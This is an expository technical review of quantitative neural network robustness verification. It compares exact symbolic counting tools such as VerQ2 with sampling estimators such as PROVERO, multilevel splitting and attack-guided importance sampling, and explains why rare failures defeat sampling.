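# Verifying neural networks by combining exact symbolic reasoning with sampling

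## The quantity being measured and the proposal to combine two kinds of verifier

Neural network verification is the study of what a trained network does on untested inputs, using proof where possible and measurement otherwise. Much of the work concerns the robustness of classifiers, which are networks that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier is robust if it gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. Many classifiers are not robust, and changes too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. These errors are serious in a car that reads street signs or an implant that acts on a patient's measurements.

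Quantitative verification measures the share of slightly changed inputs that a network gets wrong. Two kinds of tool do this. Symbolic tools analyze the formulas that make up the network and can return exact answers, but they slow down sharply as networks grow. Sampling tools run the network on randomly chosen inputs and return estimates. They can handle very large networks but miss rare failures. Several researchers have therefore proposed combining the two.

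### The robustness measure R

An input to a classifier is a list of numbers called features: the brightness of each pixel, say, or a set of medical measurements. The network passes them through layers of units. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero:

h_j = ReLU(Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

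Later hidden layers do the same with the previous layer's values. The output layer has one unit per class and skips the ReLU step. The class with the highest output is the network's answer, written argmax N(X). Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is a deterministic function, so any probability concerns only which input arrives.

A verification query starts from an input X_c that the network classifies correctly, together with limits on how far each feature may move. The set S of all inputs within those limits is the perturbation region. Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, define robustness as the share of that region on which the class does not change:

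R = |{X in S : argmax N(X) = argmax N(X_c)}| / |S|

The failure rate is p = 1 − R. The vertical bars denote the number of inputs in a set. S is finite, though often extremely large, because a computer stores each feature with finitely many digits. Some tools treat the features as real numbers and compare volumes instead, which gives nearly the same ratio.

Most verifiers check only whether the region contains any failure, that is, whether R is below 1, and do not compute R itself. An example from 2024 shows how much this leaves out. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues trained two networks to detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a person's voice. They took the data of a patient with the disease and let two measurements take any value in the expected range, holding the other 20 fixed. The networks store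 numbers coarsely, with 33 possible values per measurement, so the region holds 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | one, of 60 units | two, of 15 units each |
| Accuracy | 84.21% | 89.47% |
| Failures among the 1,089 inputs | 12 | 273 |
| R for this region | 0.989 | 0.749 |
| Average R over 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 |
| Lowest R found | 0.427 | 0.749 |

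A yes/no verifier reports that neither network is robust for this patient, but A does far better than B when measured by the counts. Over 11 regions, though, B has the higher average, and its worst result is much better than A's. B's lowest value equals its value for this patient, so this patient's region seems to be B's worst. Eleven regions are few to average over, but with the counts a buyer can at least decide whether one important case, the typical case or the worst case should matter most.

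One can also use a yes/no verifier to put a lower bound on the distance from X_c to the nearest failure, by repeating the query with regions of different sizes. Downing and Bultan object that this distance ignores how densely failures occur. Two networks can have their nearest failures at the same distance even though one fails on many more inputs beyond that point.

### Symbolic tools and sampling tools

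A symbolic quantitative verifier turns the network and the region into constraints, which are formulas that an input must satisfy to end up in a given class. It can do this with symbolic execution, which follows every possible path of a computation using formulas in place of concrete values. In a ReLU network, the path forks at each hidden unit according to whether the unit's sum is positive or negative. A second program then computes how many inputs satisfy the formulas (model counting) or how much space they fill. An exact count is sound, meaning that it is certain to be true if the method's assumptions hold. VerQ2, the tool that produced the Parkinson's figures, works this way. The method is slow because counting every solution is harder than finding one, which is already difficult in yes/no verification, and because the number of paths multiplies as hidden units are added.

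A sampling verifier treats the network as a black box. It draws inputs at random from the region, runs the network on each, and estimates R as the share of correct answers, with a statistical margin of error. The running time is the time for one run multiplied by the number of runs, so the method can handle large networks. But Converse, Filieri and colleagues note in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* that the guarantees of such methods are only probabilistic. A sample without failures is consistent with both R = 1 and an R slightly below 1. If one input in a million fails, a thousand random draws will find no failures about 99.9% of the time.

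### The argument for a hybrid

Downing and Bultan made their case in a four-page workshop paper that presents an argument but no experiments. They begin with tasks where nobody expects perfection, such as driving. A car can be certain never to crash only if it doesn't move, and heavy rain will sometimes hide lane markings from a network, as it does from a human driver. A yes/no verifier would reject every candidate network, so it is more useful to ask which one misreads the road least often.

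Symbolic analysis can separate a fully robust region from a nearly robust one, which sampling cannot do. For regions with lower robustness, sampling reaches a usable approximation much faster than symbolic analysis does. A verifier that balanced the two could therefore serve networks that neither method serves well alone. The paper adds that hybrids such as Driller, DigFuzz and JDoop had already succeeded in testing ordinary software. It also mentions a different approach, building model counters and volume calculators specially for ReLU constraints, much as the yes/no verifier Reluplex adapted a standard algorithm for linear constraints.

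They call the strengths of the two methods "partially" complementary, but they give too little attention to the qualifier. Sampling works poorly when R is close to 1, and symbolic tools work poorly on large networks regardless of R. A large network with R close to 1 is therefore hard for both, and simply having both available does not help.

An earlier version of the idea came from program analysis. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed two hypotheses, which they called informal. The first is that correctness properties of networks should be probabilistic, and they give two reasons for it. Real inputs follow some distribution, so a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. Training is also a random process, so a trained network will rarely be correct on every input.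 The second reason is weaker. Randomness in training may explain why failures exist, but whether they are acceptable depends on where the network operates.

Mangal and colleagues' second hypothesis is that symbolic analysis of the network should cut out redundant sampling. They suggested this because neither ordinary verification nor ordinary testing suits a probabilistic property, which need not hold for all inputs and is not refuted by a single counterexample. That leaves drawing inputs from the distribution and counting violations, which takes a prohibitive number of draws when violations are rare.

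In a companion paper, *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) consider pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the whole input distribution. They want to measure the probability that the distance between a pair's outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between its inputs. This quantity differs from R, but the division of labour they describe applies to R unchanged. They sketched an algorithm but had not yet evaluated it.

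### Whole queries or parts of a region

"Combining" the two kinds of tool can mean two different things, and they have different prospects.

One way to combine the two kinds of verifier is to send each query, whole, to whichever tool suits it. A verifier might first spend a minute trying to prove the region free of failures or to count them exactly, then fall back on sampling if the minute runs out. Every answer then comes from a single method and has that method's kind of guarantee. Downing and Bultan's wording suggests this approach, since they write of allocating regions with high robustness and regions with low robustness. But nobody knows R before the query, so the dispatcher has to guess it, perhaps from a small first sample. An attempted proof that runs out of time also contributes nothing to the answer.

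The other approach is to divide a single region into parts, such as boxes. Symbolic analysis proves some parts wholly safe and others wholly unsafe, and sampling handles only the undecided parts. Even an incomplete proof helps, because if it covers 90% of the region, only the remaining 10% is subject to sampling error. The second hypothesis of Mangal and colleagues fits this approach, since their symbolic step is meant to shrink the region that must be sampled.

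Sampling can also help exact reasoning. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to locate the border between safe and unsafe inputs. They then use regression trees, a statistical method, to divide the input space near that border into boxes. The method produces a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. The samples determine where the space is divided, but the guarantee does not depend on them.

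### An attacker does not draw at random

One can fairly ask whether R is worth computing, because it describes what happens to an input chosen at random from the region, while an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one failure.

Downing and Bultan write that a network with more misclassified inputs in a region is more prone to adversarial attacks. That holds for an attacker who guesses at random, who would need on average about 91 tries to make network A fail in the Parkinson's region and about four for network B. But the region has only 1,089 inputs, so an attacker could try them all and find a failure in both networks. In larger regions, attackers follow the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change most lowers the correct class's score, and the number of failures hardly matters to them.

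The measured gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to attack is large. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested ResNet18, a common image network, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using only images it already classified correctly. When every pixel value could move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, uniformly random noise left the class unchanged 99.3% of the time. A ten-step gradient attack within the same limits changed the class of about 94% of the images. *Research Team Status*, a progress report posted on the SoS-VO security-research portal, reports adversarial perturbations even for networks with a probability above 99.999% of being locally robust.

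The objection does not apply when R is exactly 1, because then there is no failure for an attacker to find. Against an attacker, the important distinction is therefore between full and nearly full robustness. The hybrid's symbolic half is the part meant to establish that distinction, and the sampling half's estimates offer little protection against an attacker.

The usual reply is that many networks face no attacker. In the guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in benign settings, where engineers need the risk to be below an acceptable threshold, not zero. Safety engineers already use such thresholds, such as the target probability of failure per demand for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system. Mangal and colleagues likewise call worst-case robustness too strong a requirement for non-malicious settings. But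 Zhao cautions that safety is a property of a whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that no rigorous method yet exists for turning a network's R into a failure rate for the car that uses it.

The other half of the reply is that R can rank networks that all fail the yes/no test. This is sensible as long as nobody reads the result as a ranking of resistance to attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 trained models. Training against deliberate attacks generally improved robustness to random noise as well, but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Methods aimed at random noise kept accuracy high and did well on noise, but produced networks that were less resistant to attack. A buyer who looked only at R could easily pick one of these networks without noticing that weakness.

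### The choice of distribution

R as defined above gives every input in the region the same weight, which amounts to assuming that all perturbations within the limits are equally likely. The more general quantity is the probability that the class survives when perturbations follow some stated distribution D:

R_D = Pr(argmax N(X) = argmax N(X_c)), with X drawn from D

In the Parkinson's region, equal weight means treating every combination of the two voice measurements as equally likely. If real voices rarely produce the combinations on which B fails, its 273 failures may matter less in a clinic than A's 12.

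When there are many features, equal weight also favours large perturbations. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan calculate that about 86% of the volume of a ball of radius 4 around a 784-pixel image lies farther than 3.99 from the centre. Uniform sampling from such a ball therefore tests almost only perturbations of nearly the maximum size. In their experiments on handwritten digits, virtually every point drawn from the ball also had some pixel darker than black or brighter than white, so the region had to be restricted to valid pixel values before the failures in it were meaningful.

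The result depends on the distribution from which the perturbations are drawn. When Wang and colleagues doubled the permitted change to 16 steps out of 255, ResNet18 kept the correct class 97% of the time under uniform noise and 95% under Gaussian noise. They then trained a small model to cause as many failures as possible with perturbations inside the same limits. Under that learned distribution the figure fell to 76%, and a standard set of attacks reduced it to zero.

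Those four results form a single scale. Wang and colleagues proved that the minimum of R_D over a set of permitted distributions lies between worst-case robustness and the value for any one distribution in the set, and that it equals worst-case robustness once the set includes distributions with all their weight on a single point. An attacker is, in effect, the least favourable distribution, so the complaints about adversaries and about distributions differ only in how bad a distribution one considers.

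This weakens the comparison argument more than its defenders allow. Under uniform noise, ResNet18 beat the larger ResNet50 by 97.2% to 94.9%, but under the learned distributions ResNet50 led by 86.8% to 76.3%. Part of that gap comes from the image features the perturbation generator uses. When both networks faced generators built on the same features, ResNet50's lead shrank to between 0.4 and 4 points, depending on the features. A ranking by R applies to one kind of noise, so anyone who reports it should name that noise.

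### What became of the proposal

Downing and Bultan do not appear to have built the hybrid. The closest work is a plan from the same year, Downing's doctoral research proposal *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023). It proposed pushing ranges of input values through the layers to obtain a range for each output. If the lowest possible output for the correct class exceeds the highest possible output for every other class, the region is fully robust. If the ranges overlap, the tool would estimate R from the extent of the overlap, then refine the estimate by splitting cases on whether a unit's sum is positive or negative. Like the proposed hybrid, this would have combined a proof of full robustness with an estimate of partial robustness. But the estimate would have relied on assumptions about how values spread within the ranges, with no statistical guarantee. The plan used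 random sampling only to check the results, in runs of at least two hours per query.

The two tools that followed each used only one of the methods. VerQ2, from 2024, is symbolic. MuL2, which Downing and Bultan presented in 2025, uses only sampling. It searches for as many failures as it can find around many inputs at once, and it does not estimate R. In May 2026, the list of Downing's papers on UC Santa Barbara's *Publications* page included no verifier that combines the methods. According to Downing's home page in March 2026, Downing was still a doctoral student, with current projects on both methods, including symbolic execution, model counting and directed sampling. As of December 2026, no dissertation or newer paper appears to be public.

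## Estimating robustness by sampling, and why rare failures defeat it

The failure rate p determines how many runs a sampling verifier needs. When failures are common, a few thousand runs are enough to estimate R well. When failures are rare, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p, and sampling can show that p is zero only by testing every input in the region.

### The plain estimator

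Draw n inputs independently and uniformly from the perturbation region, run the network on each, and let Z_i be 1 if the network gets the i-th input wrong and 0 if it does not. The estimate of p is the share of failures:

p̂ = (Z_1 + … + Z_n) / n

Each Z_i has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws leaves the mean at p and divides the variance by n, so the standard error, which is the typical distance between p̂ and p, is

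SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The estimate of R is 1 − p̂, with the same standard error.

Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, turns this into a guarantee:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance ε of 0.01 and an error probability δ of 0.01, this comes to about 26,500 samples. The formula does not depend on the network or the region, so the same number is enough for a voice classifier with 15 hidden units and an image network with 50 million.

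But ε is an absolute error. A tolerance of 0.01 is fine when p is 0.3 and useless when p is one in ten million. For small p the relative error matters more:

SE / p = √((1 − p) / (pn)) ≈ 1 / √(pn)

Here pn is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, or 100/p samples. Engineers use the same rule when they estimate the reliability of structures and machines. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives it as 10^(r+2) samples for a failure rate near 10^(−r).

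### A sample without failures

Suppose the network answers all n samples correctly. Then p̂ is 0, and putting 0 into the formula for the standard error gives 0 as well, which wrongly suggests certainty. It is more useful to ask how large p could be. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

and this is below δ whenever p exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. Anyone who sees no failures can therefore state, with error probability at most δ, that

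p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

The bound is about 3/n for δ = 0.05 and 4.6/n for δ = 0.01. If p is above the bound, the probability of drawing a clean sample is at most δ. The probability that p is above the bound given a clean sample is different, because it also depends on how likely each value of p was before sampling.

The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Avoiding repeated inputs helps very little. If exactly one input in the region fails, testing m different inputs out of |S| misses it with probability 1 − m/|S|, so a 99% chance of finding it requires testing 99% of the region. Establishing p = 0 by testing requires trying every input. This is infeasible for images, since 784 pixels with ten permitted values each give 10^784 inputs.

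### A region with 374 failures

Take a region of 2,951,578,112 inputs in which, by an exact count, 374 are failures. The failure rate is p ≈ 1.27 × 10⁻⁷.

| Goal | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| One failure expected (1/p) | 7.9 million |
| 99% chance of at least one failure (ln(100)/p) | 36 million |
| Standard error of 10% of p (100/p) | 789 million |
| Certainty (every input) | 2,952 million |

A verifier that stops after one million samples finds no failures 88% of the time and reports p̂ = 0. Otherwise it finds at least one and reports a rate at least about eight times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but none of its possible estimates is close to the true rate, and the most common one, zero, makes the network look safer than it is. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a study of accelerated testing for autonomous vehicles, also warns that rarity leads to dangerous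 underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

How long 36 million samples take depends on the network. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) ran 10 billion samples through a very small network in about three minutes. At that speed, one could test this whole region in under a minute, without needing a statistical estimate. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) measured about 0.003 seconds per sample on large image networks, so 36 million samples would take about 30 hours for one query.

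### PROVERO: testing against a threshold

Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO for cases where it is enough to know whether p is below an acceptable level. The user sets a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. PROVERO answers "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ θ, and "No" with at least the same probability if p > θ + η. Either answer is acceptable if p is between θ and θ + η. Baluta and colleagues call the method sound in the sense that they have proved these probabilities, so an answer can still be wrong with probability up to δ.

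The building block is a test that separates two candidate rates, θ₁ < θ₂. It draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ′)

samples, where δ′ is the error probability allowed for this one test, and compares p̂ with a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which resemble Hoeffding's inequality but are tighter for small rates. A p̂ below the cut-off rules out p > θ₂, and a p̂ above it rules out p ≤ θ₁. PROVERO applies the test repeatedly:

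1. It tests the interval from 0 to θ. A low result rules out p > θ, and PROVERO stops with "Yes".
2. It tests the interval from θ + η to 1. A high result rules out p ≤ θ + η, and PROVERO stops with "No".
3. If neither test settles the matter, it halves both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the threshold fixed, and tries again. It skips any interval that is no wider than η.
4. Once both intervals have shrunk to η, it runs a last test on the interval from θ to θ + η and returns the result.

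Each test gets an equal share of δ, so the chance that any of them misleads stays below δ in total.

A test on a narrow interval needs many more samples than one on a wide interval, because the sample count has the squared width (θ₂ − θ₁)² in its denominator. If the true rate p is far from θ, a wide interval is enough. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true rate of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples. If the true rate were 0.1005, no wide interval could be relied on to decide, and the last test alone would take about 7.5 million samples.

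Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 networks that read handwritten digits, with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and on five photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. They compared it with ERAN, a yes/no verifier that uses bound propagation (pushing ranges of values through the layers). On the digit networks, once pixels could change by more than 0.05 of the brightness range, ERAN was inconclusive for over half the inputs. PROVERO finished within its ten-minute limit in all of those cases and gave a definite answer in more than 95% of them. ERAN timed out on all five photograph classifiers, while PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image. PROVERO also returned "Yes" wherever ERAN proved a region free of failures.

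This is a real gain in scale, but ERAN tried to prove the stronger claim that p = 0. Even at the strictest setting in the comparison, θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, a "Yes" from PROVERO rules out only failure rates above 0.0011, so a region where one input in a thousand fails can pass, and so can the region with 374 failures.

At that setting, PROVERO used 687 times fewer samples than plain estimation, but the baseline relied on a loose bound that requires 55 million samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy with about 10.6 million, which reduces the saving to roughly 130-fold. Little of that saving comes from stopping early. In all the reported experiments, θ is no larger than η, so PROVERO skips the left-hand intervals and can answer "Yes" only at the last test. By the formula, running the whole sequence at this setting takes about 83,100 samples, and the median run took 83,121.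 Most of the saving comes from the Chernoff bounds, which take advantage of how little a rate close to zero varies from sample to sample.

The largest perturbation at which PROVERO still certified a failure rate of about one in a thousand for an image was correlated with the smallest perturbation at which a gradient attack on that image succeeded. Across images, the correlation averaged 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another, although it was as low as 0.39 for single networks. So images that withstand random noise also tend to be harder to attack. The correlation helps rank images, but it doesn't give a lower limit on the perturbation an attacker needs.

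### Multilevel splitting

Rare-event methods estimate small p by taking most of their samples near the failures. Webb and colleagues adapted one of these, adaptive multilevel splitting, which refines a method that Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to estimate particle transmission. Adaptive splitting needs a score that measures how close an input is to failing. For a classifier, the natural score s(x) is the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output of the correct class, so an input fails when s(x) ≥ 0.

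The method sets a series of rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 and writes the rare probability as a product of common ones:

p = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

With the settings Webb and colleagues used, a run goes as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the region and score them.
2. Put the first level at the score that the best 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
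4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or falls below the level. This spreads the copies over the set of inputs above the level.
5. Repeat from the scoring step until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions.

For the region with 374 failures, splitting would take six rounds of moves and a last fraction of about 0.127, since 0.1⁶ × 0.127 = 1.27 × 10⁻⁷. Each round takes 10 million runs of the network, for a total of about 60 million. If the moves spread the copies perfectly, the relative error would be about 8%. Plain sampling needs 789 million runs to reach a relative error of 10%. For common failures, plain sampling needs fewer runs than splitting. At p = 10⁻⁴, it reaches 10% relative error with a million runs, while splitting at these settings would use 30 million.

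Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network came with 500 properties that an exact verifier could settle, and 172 of them had violations. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no violations for the eight properties where they were rarest. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. On an image network with two million parameters, its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Zhang and colleagues, who created PRBench, recommend splitting especially where robustness is very high.

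When a region contains no failures, the levels keep moving towards zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run once the estimate falls below a chosen P_min, and report zero. In one experiment they set P_min to e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. That is still far larger than 10⁻⁷⁸⁴, the share of a single failure among the 10^784 images mentioned above. A reported zero is also only as reliable as the random moves that produced it.

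Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, showed how much the estimate depends on those moves. With too few steps per round, the copies stay close to their parents and the method underestimates p. On a digit network, it needed at least 500 steps to reach the reference value. On ResNet18, which has 11 million parameters, it estimated p as zero at every setting they tried, although other samplers found a positive rate. Their version replaces the hard levels with a smooth preference for high scores and uses the network's gradient to steer each step. It needed only ten steps on the digit network. It also worked on a simple linear model with a known failure rate of 10⁻¹², where random steps that ignored the gradient did badly.

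These are good results for speed, but no independent value of p was available for the real networks, and the digit network's reference value came from a long run of the same gradient-based method. Agreement between runs shows that the sampler has converged to a stable estimate, but it may still have missed some failures. An earlier paper, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021), uses splitting to test whether p is below a critical level, as PROVERO does with plain samples, and derives guarantees that hold at finite sample sizes.

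### Importance sampling guided by attacks

The other main approach is to draw inputs from a different distribution Q, chosen so that failures are common, and correct for the change. If D is the original distribution, each failure found counts with weight D(x)/Q(x):

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Z_i D(X_i)/Q(X_i), with X_i drawn from Q

The average is correct as long as Q can produce every failure that D can. Its error depends on how well Q matches the failures. The ideal Q would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under D. A single sample would then give p exactly, but building this Q would require already knowing p.

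An adversarial attack offers a practical substitute. Under Gaussian noise, the failure nearest the original input is also the most probable, and attacks are good at finding nearby failures. If the border between right and wrong answers were flat and lay d standard deviations of the noise from the input, the failure probability p would be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds d, about 10⁻⁶ for d = 4.75 and 10⁻¹² for d = 7.03. Real borders are curved, so one centres Q on the attack's result and samples there to correct the estimate from the flat case.

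Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, did this accurately for networks trained on handwritten digits and on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet. The aerospace and defence company Thales published a package, *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), that offers both the flat-border estimate and the sampled correction, and can use attacks to find the starting point.

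Importance sampling has to find a failure first, which seriously limits it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that it is therefore at least as hard as searching for a failing input. If the search fails, the estimate is likely to be zero, which is as uninformative as the result from plain sampling.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

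The smallest rates in recent work come from language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often random text makes a small model output a particular word fragment next, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over the text often found no examples and returned zero. They applied splitting to the model's internal values just before the output layer, which vary continuously and are easier to explore than text. Under error measures that penalize over- and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model.

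This method adds the assumption that the distribution it samples from, which is fitted to the internal values, is accurate in the tail. If the fit is poor there, so is the estimate. Wu and Hilton's earlier method tends to overestimate rare events, which may be a better error for a safety check than underestimating them. Parulekar and Liu found that the earlier method can perform better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily than overestimates.

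*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of score by learning from labelled examples how far an input lies from known failures. It then runs a form of splitting on that score. On handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of a conventional splitting method, which overestimated p by more than a factor of two. However, the test was easy because the mean failure rate was about 0.4%. At that rate, plain sampling estimates p to within 10% using about 25,000 samples, while SCARCE used at least 660,000.

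SCARCE also guarantees that, whenever the user stops, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits overestimates, but a safety case needs a limit on underestimates, since the dangerous error is an estimate far below the true value.

### Isolated pockets of failures

All these methods rely on something that leads to the failures, such as a rising score, a gradient, a successful attack or a set of labelled examples. Nothing leads to an isolated pocket of failures. Suppose most failures lie along a broad border, where the score climbs steadily, and a few lie in a small pocket surrounded by inputs that the network classifies correctly with a wide margin. Splitting discards the inputs around the pocket in the first round or two, and every surviving copy climbs towards the border. A random step could land in the pocket, but the steps are not independent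 draws from the region, so the zero-failure bound does not apply to them. Repeated runs also miss the pocket and agree closely, so the error bars are small and do not reflect the missed failures.

Importance sampling fails in a similar way. An attack finds one failure, Q concentrates around it, and the samples never reach the pocket. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this in a two-dimensional example with three separate failure regions. As failures become rarer, samplers that adapt Q step by step easily miss the third region and settle on a biased estimate. The true value in that example came from 100 million plain samples, a check that isn't available for a large network with a tiny p.

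A partial remedy is to keep drawing some inputs from the original distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a paper on control systems, uses such a "defensive mixture". If a share λ of the samples comes from D, no weight can exceed 1/λ, and bounded weights allow a high-confidence limit on p. But only those λn ordinary samples are likely to reach a pocket that the rest of Q misses. If none of them lands there, the upper bound on the pocket's share of the region is ln(1/δ)/(λn), which is weaker than plain sampling gives for the same n.

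Bai, Huang and colleagues search for failures with mixed-integer programming instead of relying on random search. This exact optimization method can represent each ReLU unit's on/off state as a yes/no variable. They use it to find the most probable points of the failure set, then build Q around all of them. Their approach already combines symbolic reasoning, which determines where to sample, with sampling, which estimates the probability of failure. It also brings back the computational difficulty of symbolic reasoning, because finding every such point in a ReLU network is at least as hard as deciding whether any failure exists.

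## Counting failures exactly, and when that is fast

An exact counter cannot miss an isolated pocket of failures, because it covers every input in the region. Its running time depends on how many cases the network's units create and, for some counters, on how many failures there are. VerQ2, the symbolic verifier that produced the Parkinson's counts, is a good example because its method is simple and there are published results for both easy and hard regions.

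### Fixed-point values as whole numbers

VerQ2 analyzes quantized networks, which store every value in a few bits and so suit phones and medical implants, where memory and power are limited. In Downing and colleagues' experiments, each value had eight bits, four of them after the binary point, so the possible values ran from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. Multiplying by 16 turns every value into a whole number (2.75 becomes 44), so VerQ2 can describe the network with whole-number inequalities.

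Rounding complicates this slightly. The product of two values in sixteenths is in 256ths, so the network has to round each unit's weighted sum back to sixteenths. Rounding is not a linear operation, but two linear inequalities describe its result exactly. If s is the unrounded sum in 256ths and n is the rounded value in sixteenths, then

16n − 8 ≤ s < 16n + 8

For example, 0.75 × 0.3125 becomes 12 × 5 = 60. Only n = 4 satisfies the inequalities, so the rounded value is 4/16, or 0.25. VerQ2 adds n to its formulas as a new unknown and uses it wherever that unit's value enters the next layer.

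### Three branches per unit

An ordinary ReLU unit is either off or on. A quantized unit has a third case, because its output cannot exceed the largest value that fits in eight bits:

- If s < 8, the unit outputs 0.
- If s ≥ 2,024, the unit outputs the maximum, 127/16.
- Otherwise, the unit outputs the rounded value n.

VerQ2 works through the network one unit at a time and builds a tree with these three branches at each unit. Output units branch too, with −8 instead of 0 as the lower limit. At every branch, the general-purpose constraint solver Z3 checks whether any input in the region meets all the conditions collected so far. VerQ2 drops the branch if none does but keeps it if Z3 cannot decide, so it never loses an input.

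In the worst case this takes O(3^|N|) solver calls, where |N| is the number of hidden and output units. For a network with two hidden layers of 15 units and two outputs, 3^32 is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. Actual runs take far fewer calls because many units stay on one branch throughout a small region.

VerQ2 also avoids some calls to Z3 by tracking signs. Alongside each formula, it records whether the value can be negative, zero or positive. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a later unit with only negative weights and a negative bias must be off, and VerQ2 can settle that branch without Z3. It saves more calls by reusing examples. When Z3 confirms that a branch is reachable, it returns an input that reaches it. VerQ2 can evaluate that input at the next unit to see which of the three branches it follows, which shows that this branch is reachable too. Together, the two techniques gave modest speedups,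 making verification 1.43 times faster on the Parkinson's networks and 1.13 times faster on networks trained on breast-cancer data. The method's worst case is exponential.

### A count by hand

Take a toy network with two features, x and y, each of which can be any whole number from 0 to 4. The region holds 25 inputs. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 5)

Class A always scores 3, and class B scores 2h₁ + 2h₂. The original input is (2, 2), where B scores 0, so A is the correct class. An input fails if B scores more than 3. Rounding and the upper limit play no role with these small whole numbers, which leaves two branches per unit and four leaves at the end of the tree:

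| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Score of B | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 14 | 0 | none |
| on | off | 5 | 2(x − y − 1) | (3, 0), (4, 0), (4, 1) |
| off | on | 5 | 2(x + y − 5) | (3, 4), (4, 3), (4, 4) |
| on | on | 1 | 4x − 12 | (4, 2) |

Seven of the 25 inputs fail, so R is 18/25, or 0.72.

At each leaf, VerQ2 has Z3 search for an input that meets the leaf's conditions and fails. It records the input, adds a condition that excludes it, and searches again until Z3 proves that no failures remain. The leaf where only h₁ is on takes four searches, one for each failure and one to prove the list complete. A leaf with a billion correct inputs and no failures takes one search. Listing failures therefore takes few searches when there are few failures, however large the region is. Listing the correct inputs instead would take almost three billion searches in the region with 374 failures.

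Some counters compute the number of solutions without listing them. Downing and colleagues tried three of these at the leaves, using small networks that classify iris flowers. Verification took 49 seconds on average when Z3 listed the solutions, and 265 seconds with ABC, which represents the solutions as an automaton. The other two counters, Barvinok and LattE, could not solve simple leaf formulas within an hour. But only two features varied in this test, with 17 values each, so a region held 289 inputs. The test does not show which counter would be best for a leaf with millions of failures. VerQ2 uses ABC for the easier job of computing the region's size.

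If VerQ2 runs out of time, the failures listed so far give a sound upper bound on R but no lower bound. An unfinished run can therefore show that a network is bad, but not that it is good.

### The 160 Parkinson's queries

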